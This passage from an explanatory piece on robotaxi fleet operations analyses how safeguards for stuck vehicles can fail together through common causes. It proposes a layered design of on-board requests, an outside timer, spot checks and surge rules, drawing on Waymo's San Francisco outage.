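Adding a fourth safeguard with a 20% miss rate would lower the combined miss rate only to about 2.4%, whereas simply multiplying the individual rates would give 0.4%. However many safeguards the company adds, the combined rate can't fall below 2% unless one of the new ones still works during the shared fault. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one shared fault a common-cause failure.

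Safeguards can fail together even if they have no parts in common, because some scenes are hard for everybody. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of cases overall. In the hardest tenth of cases each misses 91%, and in the rest each misses 1%. Both then miss:

(10% × 91% × 91%) + (90% × 1% × 1%) ≈ 8.3%

Multiplying the averages would give 1%, which would be wrong by a factor of eight. A long line of cars beside a stadium could confuse both software and people, because it would be hard to tell whether the cars were queueing or parked.

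Shared parts make this worse, and driverless fleets have several.

- **The network.** Requests, live pictures and position reports all travel over it. A power cut can disable it, as in San Francisco, and a passenger's phone may depend on the same mast as the car's modem.
- **The map.** The car and the centre may use the same one. If it wrongly marks a parking lane as the queue for a ferry, the car waits and the centre's timer allows for a long wait.
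- **The staff.** The same people may answer requests, review alerts and make spot checks, so a surge in one of these tasks takes people from the other two.
- **The driving software.** Every car in the fleet may run the same version. This also has an advantage, because a repair can reach all of them. Waymo's November 2026 recall needed only a software update, as Hogan notes.

Some pairs of safeguards are more independent. A timer at the centre that uses GPS positions and another supplier's map does not rely on the car's interpretation of the parked cars. It does need the network, but it can treat missing data as a reason to raise an alarm. Emergency workers can also disengage a Waymo car's driving system and move the car themselves. According to Futurism, Waymo told SFGate that first responders had asked for this ability. It can help when the company's phone line is overloaded, though moving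 the cars takes police officers away from other work.

Common causes also make data from ordinary days a poor guide to mass failures. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment. If they get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about 1 in 9 million. Yet about 100 cars stopped in Wuhan on one evening. A company that had recorded only single breakdowns would have had no reason to expect this.

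A company can test whether its safeguards tend to fail together by recording which ones missed each stuck vehicle. Suppose that, of 100 cases found by spot checks, the on-board check missed 20 and the outside timer missed 10. If the two fail independently, about 2 cases should appear in both groups. If 8 do, the safeguards share a weakness, which an engineer can look for in those 8 cases. The spot checks must use separate evidence, such as camera pictures, or they may miss the same cases as the safeguards.

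### A layered design for the example fleet

One way to combine the safeguards is to let each cover what the previous one is likely to miss.

The car still asks for help first, because nothing else is as fast. It could also ask after every unexplained minute, but that would add about 1,500 requests an hour with 1,500 vehicles on the road. At a minute each, they would occupy 25 assistants. This design leaves those cases to a timer at the operations centre, which has three rules:

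- Only a new shortest distance to the destination resets the five-minute limit. A new route resets it only if someone outside the car has confirmed the detour, and a third pass along the same stretch triggers an alert at once.
- The car's own explanation cannot extend the limit. Outside evidence can, such as a closed railway crossing on the map or other companies' cars standing in the same place.
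- If position reports stop, the clock keeps running.

If outside evidence explains 90% of the long stops, this timer produces 52 false alarms an hour, as in the earlier example. If it explains none, the timer produces 335, which would take nearly six assistants to handle. All alerts and requests join one list, ranked by danger, whether the car is blocking others, whether it has a passenger and how long it has waited. The ranking never removes a car from the list.

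Seven assistants make spot checks, one reviews alerts and 62 answer requests. In the earlier example with 50 requests a minute, about 7% of requests would have to wait, for 5 seconds on average, compared with 0.5% when all 70 assistants answered requests. This adds little delay on an ordinary day.

Out of every 100 stuck cars, suppose the on-board check catches 47.5 within a minute, the outside timer catches 90% of the others after five minutes, and spot checks find the last 5 or so after 42 minutes. The average delay is:

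(0.475 × 1) + (0.4725 × 5) + (0.0525 × 42) ≈ 5 minutes

Without the spot checks, the last twentieth of cases would have to wait four hours for somebody to complain, and the average would be about 15 minutes. This assumes that every check succeeds and that no fault disables all the layers, so the real average would be higher.

A surge needs different rules, and they should start automatically. The length of the queue is a better trigger than the utility's repair estimates, which misled Waymo in San Francisco, because the company can measure it directly. With 30-second answers, 70 cars in the queue means that a new request will wait about half a minute. At that point:

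- Cars stop asking for confirmation where they can safely treat the junction as a four-way stop.
- The company accepts no new trips in the affected area and parks cars until the queue shrinks.
- Each car has one place in the queue, however often it repeats its request.
- Separate staff answer calls from the police and fire service.

It is better to reduce requests before moving the seven spot checkers to the queue as well, because spot checks are most valuable on the kind of night when other safeguards are likely to fail together. If the first rule halves requests, the 63 other assistants can easily keep up and all seven can carry on with spot checks. While the queue lasts, though, managers will be tempted to move them. Each assistant who answers requests keeps ten cars driving (2 answers a minute for 5 minutes), so keeping all seven on spot checks leaves 70 more cars standing. A compromise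 is to keep two, who could check the 680 or so cars that are not waiting for an answer about once an hour and would find a silently stuck one after 33 minutes on average.

None of these rules helps a car that has lost its connection, so the car has to fall back on its own default. When 100 cars in one district stop reporting, the centre should treat them as one incident so that a single manager can stop new trips and call the police. If each car raised a separate alert, the alerts would only join the queue.

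In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring proof that companies can handle an earthquake. A drill could supply some of that proof for a design like this. The company could replay a busy evening's requests at ten times the normal rate, cut the connection to a group of test cars, and hide a few stuck cars that have not asked for help. The time staff took to find those cars would be a better test than how quickly they answered requests on average.
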